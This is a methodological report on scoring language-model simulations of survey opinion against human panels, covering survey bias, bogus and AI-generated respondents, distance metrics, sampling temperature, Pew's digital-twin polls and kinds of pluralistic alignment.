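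Two surveys can report different opinions for the same population, and there are no official figures on opinions to check them against. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of American respondents under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that Pew Research Center repeated the question word for word on its probability panel a month later and found 3%. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults said abortion should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in the panel. A model that matched the panel on abortion would have a total variation distance of 0.25 from the opt-in poll.

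### What weighting costs and what it can't repair

Weighting corrects a sample's make-up at the price of some precision. If respondent i has weight wᵢ, the effective sample size is approximately

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Suppose the earlier survey, in which graduates are 60% of the respondents but only 40% of the population, has 1,000 respondents. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 and everyone else gets 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 1,167, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,167, or about 857. With 800 graduates, the weights would be 0.5 and 3, and the effective sample size would fall to 500. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers. Weighting reduces precision less when the groups it adjusts differ strongly in their opinions.

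Some of this inequality is deliberate. When Pew Research Center reduced one survey from 8,512 people to 6,700 for its synthetic poll, it kept every non-Hispanic Asian respondent so that the group would be large enough to study. Each of these respondents had to count for less in the national figures.

Weighting by education removes bias only if the graduates who answered resemble the graduates who didn't. Weighting also relies on people describing themselves truthfully. Mercer and Lau found signs that careless respondents in opt-in samples often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers look for people in these groups and pay for their answers. Weighting by age then treats these careless answers as the views of young adults.

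### Bogus respondents

Some people take surveys only for the reward and make no effort to answer truthfully. Pollsters call them bogus respondents. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) used four trap questions to look for them among 11,114 people in an opt-in survey from November 2024. For example, 10% of the sample claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a railroad agency that closed in 1920. At least one trap question caught 18% of the sample.

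These respondents tend to say "yes" and to pick options near the top of the list, rather than choosing at random. When "They should not be allowed to stay in the country legally" was the first of two answers about undocumented immigrants, 43% chose it, compared with 34% when it came second. Across 13 questions, coming first added an average of 7 points to an answer. Removing everyone who failed a trap cut this to 3 points. Keeping only people whom Mercer could find in a voter file raised it to 9, because this removed many genuine respondents who had refused to give their names and addresses.

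Removing bogus respondents can make a survey's result less accurate. Before any screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%, close to Trump's actual 2-point lead. The three screening methods turned the tie into a Harris lead of 3 to 7 points. The genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and the bogus ones, who mostly claimed to have voted for Trump, had offset this. A model that gave the actual election result would therefore have been closer to the unscreened sample than to the screened ones.

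### Answers from AI

Chatbots can contaminate a survey by completing it on their own or by helping a person write answers. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for the first kind of contamination among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11–16% of the responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as automated and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like those of old-fashioned scripts than of chatbots, and differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times more than automation did.

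Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the survey company Prolific funded this study and built its detection tool. The tool correctly classified 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by people. But the political scientist Sean Westwood, who had earlier shown that a chatbot could pass as a respondent, objects that outside researchers can't check the tool.

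Respondents who use chatbots to help them answer are more common. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran several surveys with 250 participants in total and found that the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory found clear signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions, including the answer "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do." Much of this evidence comes from written answers. The share of people choosing each option on a multiple-choice question is probably less affected, because clicking on one of four options takes less effort than asking a chatbot.

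AI-generated answers in the survey data would bias the comparison in the model's favor. If 10% of the "human" answers come from the model under test, the measured human distribution moves a tenth of the way towards the model's. Total variation and Wasserstein distance fall by exactly 10%, and Jensen-Shannon divergence falls by at least 10%. Answers from a different chatbot would have a similar effect if the two models tend to answer alike.

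### What each error does to the metrics

Random answers flatten the human distribution. If 10% of respondents choose among four options at random, each share becomes 0.9 times the true share plus 2.5 percentage points. The adults' answers about Trump as a role model would change from 9.1, 17.2, 20.2 and 53.5% to 10.7, 18.0, 20.7 and 50.7%. The next table shows how this affects three sets of answers, one of which matches the true shares exactly.

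| Answers compared with the survey | Total variation | Wasserstein (steps) | Jensen-Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares, clean survey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True shares, 10% random | 0.029 | 0.068 | 0.001 |
| Even shares, clean survey | 0.285 | 0.682 | 0.073 |
| Even shares, 10% random | 0.257 | 0.614 | 0.059 |
| Synthetic respondents, clean survey | 0.218 | 0.309 | 0.084 |
| Synthetic respondents, 10% random | 0.213 | 0.320 | 0.091 |

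The perfect model now appears to be wrong, and the model that ignores the question scores better on every measure. The synthetic respondents score slightly better on total variation distance, because their 49% for "not at all well" is nearer to 50.7% than to 53.5%. They score worse on the other two measures, partly because random answers add people to "very well", which no synthetic respondent chose.

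Random answering shrinks the gap between any two options by the same 10%, so it can't change the most common answer except by chance. Here "not at all well" still leads by 30 points.

Bogus respondents distort the score more when they all prefer the same option than when they answer at random. If the same 10% always chose "very well" because it comes first, the perfect model would be 0.22 steps from the survey and the synthetic respondents 0.44. Reversing the scale for half of the sample would split the bogus answers between the two ends and lower the perfect model's distance to 0.07 steps, about the same as with random answers.

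Such a preference can also change the mode when the top two options are close. Suppose their true shares are 40% and 36%. If a share e of the sample consists of bogus respondents who all choose the second option, the first option's lead becomes 0.04 × (1 − e) − e, so the second option overtakes it once e exceeds about 3.8%. Pew Research Center estimated in an earlier study that bogus respondents made up about 4% to 7% of widely used opt-in sources, so a 4-point lead in such a survey is weak evidence about which answer is most common.

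A panel that leans to one side affects Wasserstein distance most directly. If the panel's average answer is 0.2 steps too favorable, a model that matches the population perfectly will be at least 0.2 steps from the panel, because the distance can't be smaller than the difference in means. Total variation distance depends only on how many answers are wrong, not how far off they are.

Panels can also differ in how often people choose "not sure", perhaps because one survey offers the option more prominently. Wasserstein distance doesn't reflect this difference if the researcher drops the option. Jensen-Shannon divergence is most sensitive to it when one panel has no such answers. If the "not sure" share is 0% in one panel and 10% in another, with the other answers in the same proportions, the divergence between the panels is 0.052 bits. Between shares of 20% and 30%, it is only 0.010 bits, although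 the total variation distance is 0.10 in both cases.

### A second panel as a yardstick

A researcher with two human panels can calculate the most that the choice of panel could change a score. Wasserstein distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so for panels A and B and any model,

|W(model, A) − W(model, B)| ≤ W(A, B)

On smoking, the first probability panel and the first opt-in sample are 0.40 steps apart. Replacing one with the other could therefore change a model's distance by up to 0.40 steps and reverse the ranking of two models whose distances differ by less than 0.80 steps. The same reasoning holds for total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon distance, but not for Jensen-Shannon divergence.

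Many studies use a single panel as their human reference. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared simulated and human answers on two psychological scales. On a scale of belief in a just world, the Wasserstein distance between two random halves of the human sample was 0.05, while the simulations' average distance from the human answers was 0.19. On the other scale, the figures were 0.03 and 0.07. Because both halves come from the same source, they share its biases, and the distance between them reflects only chance. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to generating word ratings, recommends using at least two human datasets so that researchers can check how well human ratings agree with each other.

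Even separate panels can share a bias. The first two opt-in samples in the smoking table have a total variation distance of only 0.03 from each other, but each is at least 0.13 from the official figures. Compared with either sample, a model that gave the official shares would look four times as far from people as the two samples are from each other. A low-quality panel causes the opposite problem. The first opt-in sample is 0.16 from the first probability panel, and if that distance were the baseline, a model with a substantial error could pass as human. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that the choice of baseline can decide whether a model counts as representative.

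Pooling panels makes sense when they differ only by chance, because the larger sample lowers the noise floor. When they differ in bias, the pooled distribution may describe neither panel's population well. Combining the first probability panel and the first opt-in sample in equal parts would give a total variation distance of 0.07 from the official smoking figures, compared with 0.02 for the probability panel alone. The extra 5,000 people would lower the noise by only about 0.002. On voter turnout, pooling the same two would cut the probability panel's error from 9 points to about 4, but the opt-in sample alone was within 1 point. Without official figures, a researcher can't know whether pooling would raise or lower the probability panel's error. Scoring the model against each panel separately at least shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of panel.

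Readers also need to know where the human answers came from. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and the test conditions. Those tests measure skill rather than opinion, but the same details matter for surveys, as do the dates, weights and effective sample size. In a neighboring field, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that among papers in which people judged machine-written text, 15% didn't report the sample size and 23% didn't report the number of annotators. None had calculated in advance how large a sample the comparison needed.

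How people were recruited can show whether panel bias threatens a result. Shankar and colleagues used weighted surveys of randomly selected households as their human reference. The housing study by Cai and colleagues used 843 people from an online platform, CloudResearch Connect, with quotas and extra Republicans. Qwen's average total variation distance from those people was 0.56. Even if the platform's answers were 0.15 from the public's, as the worst opt-in sample's were on smoking, Qwen would still be at least 0.41 from the public. If Qwen's distance had been 0.10, panel bias of that size could have accounted for all of it.

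## How does the way a model is sampled change its score?

Survey errors affect only the human response distribution. The same model can produce very different response distributions for one question, depending on how the researcher obtains them.

### Where the spread comes from

A model that gives option A a token probability of 90% would write "A" in nine attempts out of ten, which isn't the same as predicting that 90% of people would choose A. Reading the probabilities takes one query and adds no sampling noise, but it only works if the response starts with the option, and a model may start with "My answer is" instead. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Survey Response Generation* that some providers return only the most likely tokens (20 in OpenAI's case), which can leave unlikely options without a probability.

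Repeated sampling draws answers from the model's first-token probabilities, so with enough draws it gives the same distribution. If the model writes a justification first, each answer depends on that text, and the share of each answer can differ from the first-token probabilities.

Researchers can also give each simulated respondent a profile, with details such as age, party and income. The spread then has two sources:

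total variance = average variance within profiles + variance of the profile averages

Suppose there are two equally common profiles, and 70% of people with the first and 30% with the second support a policy. With support coded as 1 and opposition as 0, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.21 lies within the profiles and 0.04 between them. A model that always gives each profile's majority answer also has a total variance of 0.25 and the correct 50-50 split overall. But all of its variance lies between the profiles, because it gives the same answer for everyone with the same profile, while real people with the same profile disagree.

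When a model states a distribution, it doesn't have to answer at random to express the spread. But the researcher gets only totals, with no simulated individuals whose answers to several questions could be compared.

### What temperature changes

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's sampling is. If qᵢ is the probability of option i at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

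qᵢ(T) = qᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ qⱼ^(1/T)

Temperatures below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely options, and temperatures above 1 spread it out. Near 0, the model always gives its most likely answer, which is called greedy decoding. At very high temperatures, all options become equally likely.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 2, 8, 20 and 70% to the four answers about Trump as a role model, which range from "very well" to "not at all well". The table compares the model's answers at five temperatures with those of US adults (9.1, 17.2, 20.2 and 53.5%).

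| Temperature | Model's shares (%) | Entropy (bits) | Wasserstein (steps) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon (bits) | Modal match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.284 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.1, 1.2, 7.5, 91.3 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.161 | Yes |
| 1 | 2, 8, 20, 70 | 1.23 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.038 | Yes |
| 2 | 8.3, 16.6, 26.2, 49.0 | 1.74 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.004 | Yes |
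| 5 | 16.8, 22.2, 26.7, 34.3 | 1.95 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.029 | Yes |

The formula never changes the order of the probabilities, so "not at all well" stays the top answer at every temperature. The distances do change, and they are smallest at temperature 2, where the model's entropy is close to the adults' 1.70 bits. Near temperature 0, the Wasserstein distance is twelve times as large as at temperature 2.

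Modal match can still change by chance when the researcher samples answers. At temperature 5, "not too well" would appear more often than "not at all well" in about a third of samples of 20 answers.

Temperature can also change the top answer in a simulated poll because the poll combines many profiles. Suppose 60% of the simulated respondents have a 51% probability of answering "yes", and the other 40% have a 10% probability. At temperature 1, about 35% of answers are "yes". Near temperature 0, everyone in the larger group answers "yes" and no one in the smaller group does, so the share rises to 60% and "yes" becomes the top answer.

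A higher temperature can also improve a score without adding any information about how people answer. If 70% of people answer "yes" and a model gives "yes" a probability of only 20%, the total variation distance is 0.50 at temperature 1. The distance falls towards 0.20 as the temperature rises, although the model still wrongly ranks "no" above "yes".

When a model is almost certain of an answer, the usual temperature settings make little difference. On a yes-or-no question, an answer with a probability of 99% at temperature 1 still has a probability of 95.5% at temperature 1.5. Lowering it to 70% would require a temperature of about 5.4, at which longer text would probably be incoherent.

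### Describing a distribution and sampling from one

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed that models describe the distribution of people's opinions more accurately than they sample from it. They asked five models to answer as members of groups such as Democrats or women. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235.

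Besides reading token probabilities and asking for a stated distribution, the researchers had each model write a sequence of 30 answers in one go. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers. The last column uses token probabilities adjusted with a temperature.

| Model | Stated distribution | Sequence of 30 | Token probabilities | Adjusted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
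| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | | |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Anthropic's Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

The uniform baseline scored 0.363, better than the unadjusted token probabilities of all three models that had them. Changing only the temperature moved GPT-4 from the worst score in the table to one of the better ones. The adjustment barely helped Llama, but a high enough temperature would have brought its score to the uniform baseline's 0.363, so the temperature used was evidently not the best one for these questions.

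A simpler test suggests that missing information isn't the main problem. The prompt gave the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked the model to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities for heads and tails were often far from the given ones, but its sequences and stated distributions were much closer.

Some of the gap between stated distributions and sequences is sampling noise. Meister and colleagues calculate that 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. Noise adds less than 0.115 to the distance measured for sequences, because the model's real errors are large. The model's 30 answers also aren't independent draws, because each one can depend on those already written.

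Santurkar et al. and Durmus et al. both used token probabilities, so their scores may understate how well the same models could have described public opinion. Even the stated distributions were only moderately accurate. On the US opinion and book questions, GPT-4 had an average distance of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people who guessed how the groups had answered.

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested two ways of getting a group's response distribution from GPT-4o-mini, using 84 policy questions from a US election survey of about 60,000 people. The model either answered each question 20 times as a member of the group or stated the group's distribution once. Across 20 groups defined by ideology, race and gender, the stated distribution had the lower Wasserstein distance in 77% of the 1,680 comparisons.

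The standard deviation of the sampled answers was on average 0.42 lower than that of people's answers, largely because the model often gave the same answer all 20 times. The standard deviation of the stated distributions was 0.04 higher than that of people's answers. Where people nearly agreed, the identical answers were sometimes closer to people's answers than a stated distribution that was too wide.

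### Base models and post-trained models

All these comparisons used chatbots, which, unlike base models, have had post-training (instruction tuning or similar further training). *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested how post-training affects emulation and estimation.

The study used 59 four-option questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey. Three pairs of models, each with a base and a post-trained version, answered for the whole public and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

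For emulation, each model generated 100 free-text answers per question without seeing the options, and another language model matched each answer to an option. The base models continued an interview, while the post-trained models were instructed to answer as a survey participant, at a temperature of 1.5. For estimation, the models saw the options and stated the distribution. The table gives average distances over the seven populations.

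| Model | Estimation, total variation | Estimation, Wasserstein | Emulation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.236 | 0.492 | 0.263 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.605 | 0.248 | 0.415 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.603 | 0.372 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.460 | 0.274 | 0.443 |
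| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.347 | 0.427 | 0.643 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | 0.267 | | |
| Uniform baseline | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The base models were better at emulation for every pair and population, on both metrics. The post-trained models were better at estimation, except in the 7B pair, where the better version depends on the metric. The differences in that pair are tiny, and both versions did worse than the uniform baseline.

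The metric also affects how well the base models appear to emulate human responses. They beat the uniform baseline in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 on total variation distance. Dividing the Wasserstein distance by the total variation distance gives the average number of steps that each misplaced answer has to move, which is 1.6 to 1.7 for the base models and 2.1 for the uniform baseline. The base models misplaced about as many answers as the uniform baseline did, but by fewer steps on average.

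Which method works better for a base model can depend on the metric. Emulation beat estimation for all three base models on Wasserstein distance, but estimation was better for Qwen and the larger Olmo on total variation distance. The advantage of stated distributions that Meister and colleagues found in chatbots therefore doesn't fully carry over to base models.

The post-trained models still showed collapse at the higher temperature. Their answers to a question were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' answers, measured by shared pairs of neighboring words. The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

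The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the two kinds of model had different prompts. The matching step adds error too. It agreed with a human annotator on 74% of 200 checked answers, and it rejected 13 to 21% of the base models' answers as unusable. The largest models may also behave differently, but their developers don't release the base versions.

### Matching groups without matching individuals

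A model can match a group's distribution of answers and still predict individual members' answers poorly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographics of real respondents to the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. They used one prompt to ask for the person's answer and another to ask for the probability that the person would choose each option.

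Asking for probabilities instead of single answers gave much better totals. On the US survey, the Jensen-Shannon divergence fell from 0.056–0.090 with single answers to 0.011–0.023 with probabilities. On the World Values Survey, it fell from 0.27–0.38 to 0.037–0.046 for three of the models. The fourth, Llama 8B, gave unusable output 85% of the time when asked for probabilities on that survey, so its score is based only on the few usable answers.

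Predictions for individuals improved much less. On the US survey, a table that predicted the most common answer among people with the same demographics was right 58.9% of the time, and no model beat it with either prompt. On the World Values Survey, every model was at least 11 percentage points less accurate than the table.

The simulated answers also depended too much on traits such as political views. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variance in the simulated answers. Asking for probabilities instead of single answers didn't reliably fix this. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the US survey, the share of variance explained by a demographic trait was typically too high by 8 percentage points with single answers and 10 with probabilities.

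Ahnert and colleagues tested eight ways of getting answers from models, and scored individual and group fit separately. They generated 32 million simulated answers with ten models, using four surveys of political attitudes in the United States and Germany. For individuals, they used the F1 score, which is higher when a model finds the people who gave an answer without assigning that answer to others. For groups, they used total variation distance, or Wasserstein distance when the answer options had an order.

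Forcing a model to choose one valid option, with or without written reasoning first, matched individuals' answers best overall. Asking the model to state a distribution over the options matched groups' answers best overall and in three of the four surveys. In the fourth, on voting in Germany's 2025 election, three other methods matched groups slightly better. Researchers may therefore need different methods for filling in one person's missing answer and for estimating a group's totals.

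Token probabilities were also less reliable when the researchers reversed the options or replaced their text with letters. For the largest models, agreement across these versions was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 with forced choices, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Switching between greedy decoding and the models' default temperatures had no clear effect on individual fit, as expected if temperature usually leaves each simulated person's top answer unchanged.

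### Pew's digital twins

Pew Research Center chose emulation for the synthetic poll behind the Trump examples, although it acknowledges in its *Methodology* (2026) that direct estimates of totals are generally more accurate. Pew wanted to see where a simulation fails, which requires complete answers from individual respondents, so the respondents' AI counterparts, or "digital twins", answered whole surveys. Besides the April 2026 survey with the Trump questions, Pew used one from January (6,700 people) and one from March (3,398).

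Each twin's profile contained the panelist's demographics and 71 variables from an earlier survey on political attitudes. It also included observations that GPT-5.1, in the role of a social scientist, wrote about the panelist. The twins answered one question at a time, in the same order as their human counterparts, and the prompt repeated their earlier answers.

Chapekis and colleagues report that even with all this information, the average error over nearly 300 questions was about 12 percentage points. The error is the absolute difference between the human and synthetic shares. If it is averaged over a question's K options, the total variation distance is K/2 times as large, so an error of 12 points would mean a distance of 0.12 with two options and 0.24 with four. The errors on the three Trump questions are about 11, 24 and 18 points, so two of the three are worse than average.

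Much of the error came from lost diversity. On 66% of the synthetic poll's questions, at least one option had less than 1% of the answers, compared with 1% of the questions in the human poll. Pew Research Center found the same pattern in questions about everyday life. For example, 77% of the twins reported trouble falling asleep on "some days", compared with 36% of adults, and almost none of the twins reported it every day or most days.

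The twins were also too certain. Pew Research Center reports that on opinion questions that offered "not sure", people chose it 16% of the time and twins only 4%, although the model's instructions said it was realistic not to know some things. If these shares applied to a single question and the twins' other answers were split in the same proportions as people's, the total variation distance would be 0.12.

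On 13 factual questions, the twins answered correctly about 80% of the time, and people around half the time. When a twin didn't give the right answer, it almost always chose "not sure".

### The same twins with a different model

Pew Research Center ran the January survey with both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their average errors were similar, at 13.3 points for GPT and 11.4 for Opus, but Pew found that the two polls described very different publics. Among adults, 69% were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. Opus put this share at 70% and GPT at 100%. On whether most big issues have clear solutions, GPT's 57% was close to the public's 56%, while Opus gave 25%.

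GPT tended to choose the ends of a scale, and Opus tended to choose the middle. On abortion, however, GPT put 81% of its answers on the two middle options. The published shares below are percentages, and the distances use shares rescaled to sum to 1.

| Respondents | Legal in all cases | Legal in most | Illegal in most | Illegal in all | Wasserstein (steps) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon (bits) |
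|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 23 | 37 | 28 | 11 | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 16 | 32 | 49 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.039 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 49 | 37 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.076 |

Opus is closer to the public on Wasserstein distance because it almost matches the public's split between legal and illegal. It also passes modal match, which GPT fails. GPT is closer on Jensen-Shannon divergence, mainly because no Opus twin chose "illegal in all cases", which 11% of adults chose. The two models' total variation distances are too close to rank because the published shares are rounded.

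### What repeated runs can show

Repeating a simulation with the same prompt shows how much the answers vary by chance, but not how much they depend on the prompt's format. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt twice at the default temperature of 1. On the US survey, only 1.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers and 2.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's changed between runs. Reversing the order of the options changed about 10% of the answers, and rewriting the profile as a sentence changed about 9%.

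Agreement between runs also does not show that the answers are accurate. Sonnet's single answers were right 56.3% of the time and Haiku's 58.7%, no better than the demographic table's 58.9%. Averaging over more runs would reduce the chance variation but not any error that the runs share.

Very stable answers can be a symptom of collapse. If a simulated person answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability q, the chance that two runs differ is 2q(1 − q). If that chance is 1.1%, one of the two answers has a probability of about 99.4%. A model that always gave each profile the same answer would never vary between runs, even if its answers were wrong.

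Stability over time can be just as misleading. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that the twins put Trump's approval at 46% in both January and April 2026, while among real adults it fell from 37% to 34%. The twins' estimate was therefore 9 points too high in January and 12 points too high in April, and it missed the decline. These were separate surveys rather than repeated runs.

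## Should a model reproduce the spread of opinion or its center?

A simulated survey should reproduce the spread of opinion because it exists to estimate people's answers. If 11% of adults say that abortion should be illegal in all cases and no simulated respondent does, the simulation is wrong about the public. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to confront a colleague doesn't want a random draw from public opinion. People disagree about whether a good answer would give the most popular advice, describe several views or recommend whatever the evidence supports.

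Taubenfeld and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say social simulations and synthetic data need the full diversity of human behavior, but describe their own comparison of people's and models' advice as a diagnostic tool, not a target. Their ethics statement is less neutral and advocates the fair representation of diverse populations "through distributional alignment".

The two uses may need different models. Grief-Albert and colleagues recommend base models for generating varied answers and post-trained models for predicting a population's shares. One explanation they discuss is that post-training narrows the many characters a base model can imitate to a single helpful assistant, so a researcher who asks for a Protestant's opinion gets an assistant playing a Protestant. They also mention the simpler possibility that post-training just makes the output less varied. Either way, the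 training that makes a chatbot give consistent advice could also make it a poor simulator.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can reflect disagreement:

- A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as the people in a chosen population are.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a political philosophy or a culture.
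- An Overton-pluralistic model includes all the reasonable answers in its response. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) compares three kinds of pluralistic model using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. A distributionally pluralistic model gives these answers in the same proportions, while an Overton-pluralistic model describes all three in one response. If a user wants to put people with limited mobility first, a steerably pluralistic model bases its answer on that priority.

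To test steering, Wu and Bodhwani compare the model with the group it is supposed to represent, before and after the instruction:

improvement = D(P₀, H) − D(P₁, H)

H is the group's human distribution, P₀ is the model's distribution without the instruction, P₁ is its distribution with the instruction, and D is a distance. For example, 30% of shop owners might support closing a street to cars. If a model supports the closure 60% of the time by default and 10% when playing a shop owner, its total variation distance falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The improvement is 0.10, even though the model now exaggerates the owners' opposition.

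Researchers have studied Overton pluralism much less than distributional or steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani classified 29 papers by kind of pluralism and by the people whose answers served as the reference. Some papers appear more than once, so there are 38 entries: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and four Overton.

### Matching the distribution

Sorensen and colleagues argue that training a model on average human preferences treats disagreement as noise, although disagreement carries information about what people value. They also warn that when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm, its errors and exclusions repeat across their decisions.

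"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" presents evidence that post-training moves models away from the human distribution. On questions from GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen-Shannon distance between a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and the US public rose from 0.37 before post-training to 0.53 after it. The distance also rose in almost all the paper's other comparisons. Base models may score better partly because they spread probability across the answers, which can lower the distance even if they don't predict which answers people prefer.

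For a chatbot that gives advice, the best argument for matching concerns its influence on the public as a whole. Taubenfeld and colleagues point out that when one model advises millions of people, always taking the same side of a divided question nudges all of them in the same direction. Suppose 60% of a city's residents want to close Main Street to cars, and a fraction f of all residents asks a chatbot and adopts whatever it recommends. If the chatbot always recommends closing the street, support becomes

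0.6 × (1 − f) + f = 0.6 + 0.4f

If 60% of residents support closing a street, a chatbot that always recommends closing it raises support to 70% when a quarter of the residents follow its advice. A chatbot that recommends closing the street in 60% of its conversations leaves support at 60%.

But many people change their opinion even though the total stays the same, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Two residents who ask the same question get opposite advice with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. If the advice is unrelated to what people thought before, 48% of those who follow it also end up with the opposite of their original opinion, compared with 40% when the chatbot always recommends closing the street. Nobody has received a reason that applies to their own situation.

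Sorensen and colleagues accept that random variation is undesirable in some settings, such as customer support. A chatbot can convey the distribution without sampling from it by telling every user that about 60% of residents want to close the street. This answers the objection about inconsistent advice, though a user who wanted a recommendation still doesn't have one. Researchers can score the stated shares with the same metrics they use for a simulated survey.

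Matching the spread of human opinion also reproduces common errors and prejudices. On the factual questions in Pew's synthetic survey, people were right only around half the time, so a chatbot that matched them would be too. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat a harmful opinion in proportion to its popularity. They suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers.

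This remedy changes what a good score is. Suppose people split 55%, 35% and 10% over three answers, and the last is plainly prejudiced. A model that leaves out that answer and keeps the ratio of the other two would give them 61% and 39% of the time. Its total variation distance from the public is 0.10, the share it left out. A model with a distance of 0 would be worse, because it would give the prejudiced answer 10% of the time. Researchers could remove that answer from the human distribution too, but they would need a standard other than popularity to decide which answers to remove.

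A general chatbot also has no obvious target population. In Durmus and colleagues' data, Russians were about twice as likely as Americans to prefer a strong economy over a good democracy. A chatbot that gave both countries the same mix of answers could therefore match the answers of at most one.

### Following a strong consensus

Taubenfeld and colleagues see a stronger case for matching people when they agree. If almost everyone would give the same advice, a model that favors the opposite advice departs from a clear social norm. A chatbot often has too little information about a user to tailor its advice, so what most people would recommend is a sensible default, as long as the chatbot expresses appropriate uncertainty. Taubenfeld and colleagues require at least 80% agreement, partly because a lower threshold would include more cases where the apparent majority results from chance or careless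 ratings.

One of their scenarios shows that even such a majority can be debatable. A colleague is spreading damaging lies about the user's work, but the office dislikes conflict and the boss might see a confrontation as unprofessional. The annotators favored confronting the colleague immediately, with 80% agreement, while Gemini 3 Flash recommended letting it go. Gemini's advice could still be right for someone whose boss punishes confrontation.

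Following the majority also means that people in the minority never hear their own view. A high threshold limits this problem to minorities of 20% or less, but doesn't remove it. Sorensen and colleagues discuss a different kind of center, which takes account of how strongly people object to an answer. Each person gives an answer a rating u, and a welfare function combines the ratings:

welfare = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

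The number α sets how much weight the lowest ratings get. At 0, welfare is the plain average. At 1, this formula doesn't work, so welfare is the geometric mean instead. As α grows without limit, welfare approaches the lowest rating.

Suppose 60% of residents want to close Main Street completely and the rest back a rival proposal. Each resident gives a rating of 1 to their own side's proposal, 0.1 to the other side's, and 0.6 to a compromise that closes the street only at weekends. The results are as follows.

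| Proposal | Average (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Leave it open | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Close it at weekends | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The complete closure narrowly wins on the plain average, but the compromise wins on the other two measures. Modal match would count the compromise as wrong because it is nobody's first choice. Sorensen and colleagues cite a DeepMind model that wrote consensus statements people preferred to those written by individuals. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a response many people can accept doesn't necessarily preserve the distribution of their views.

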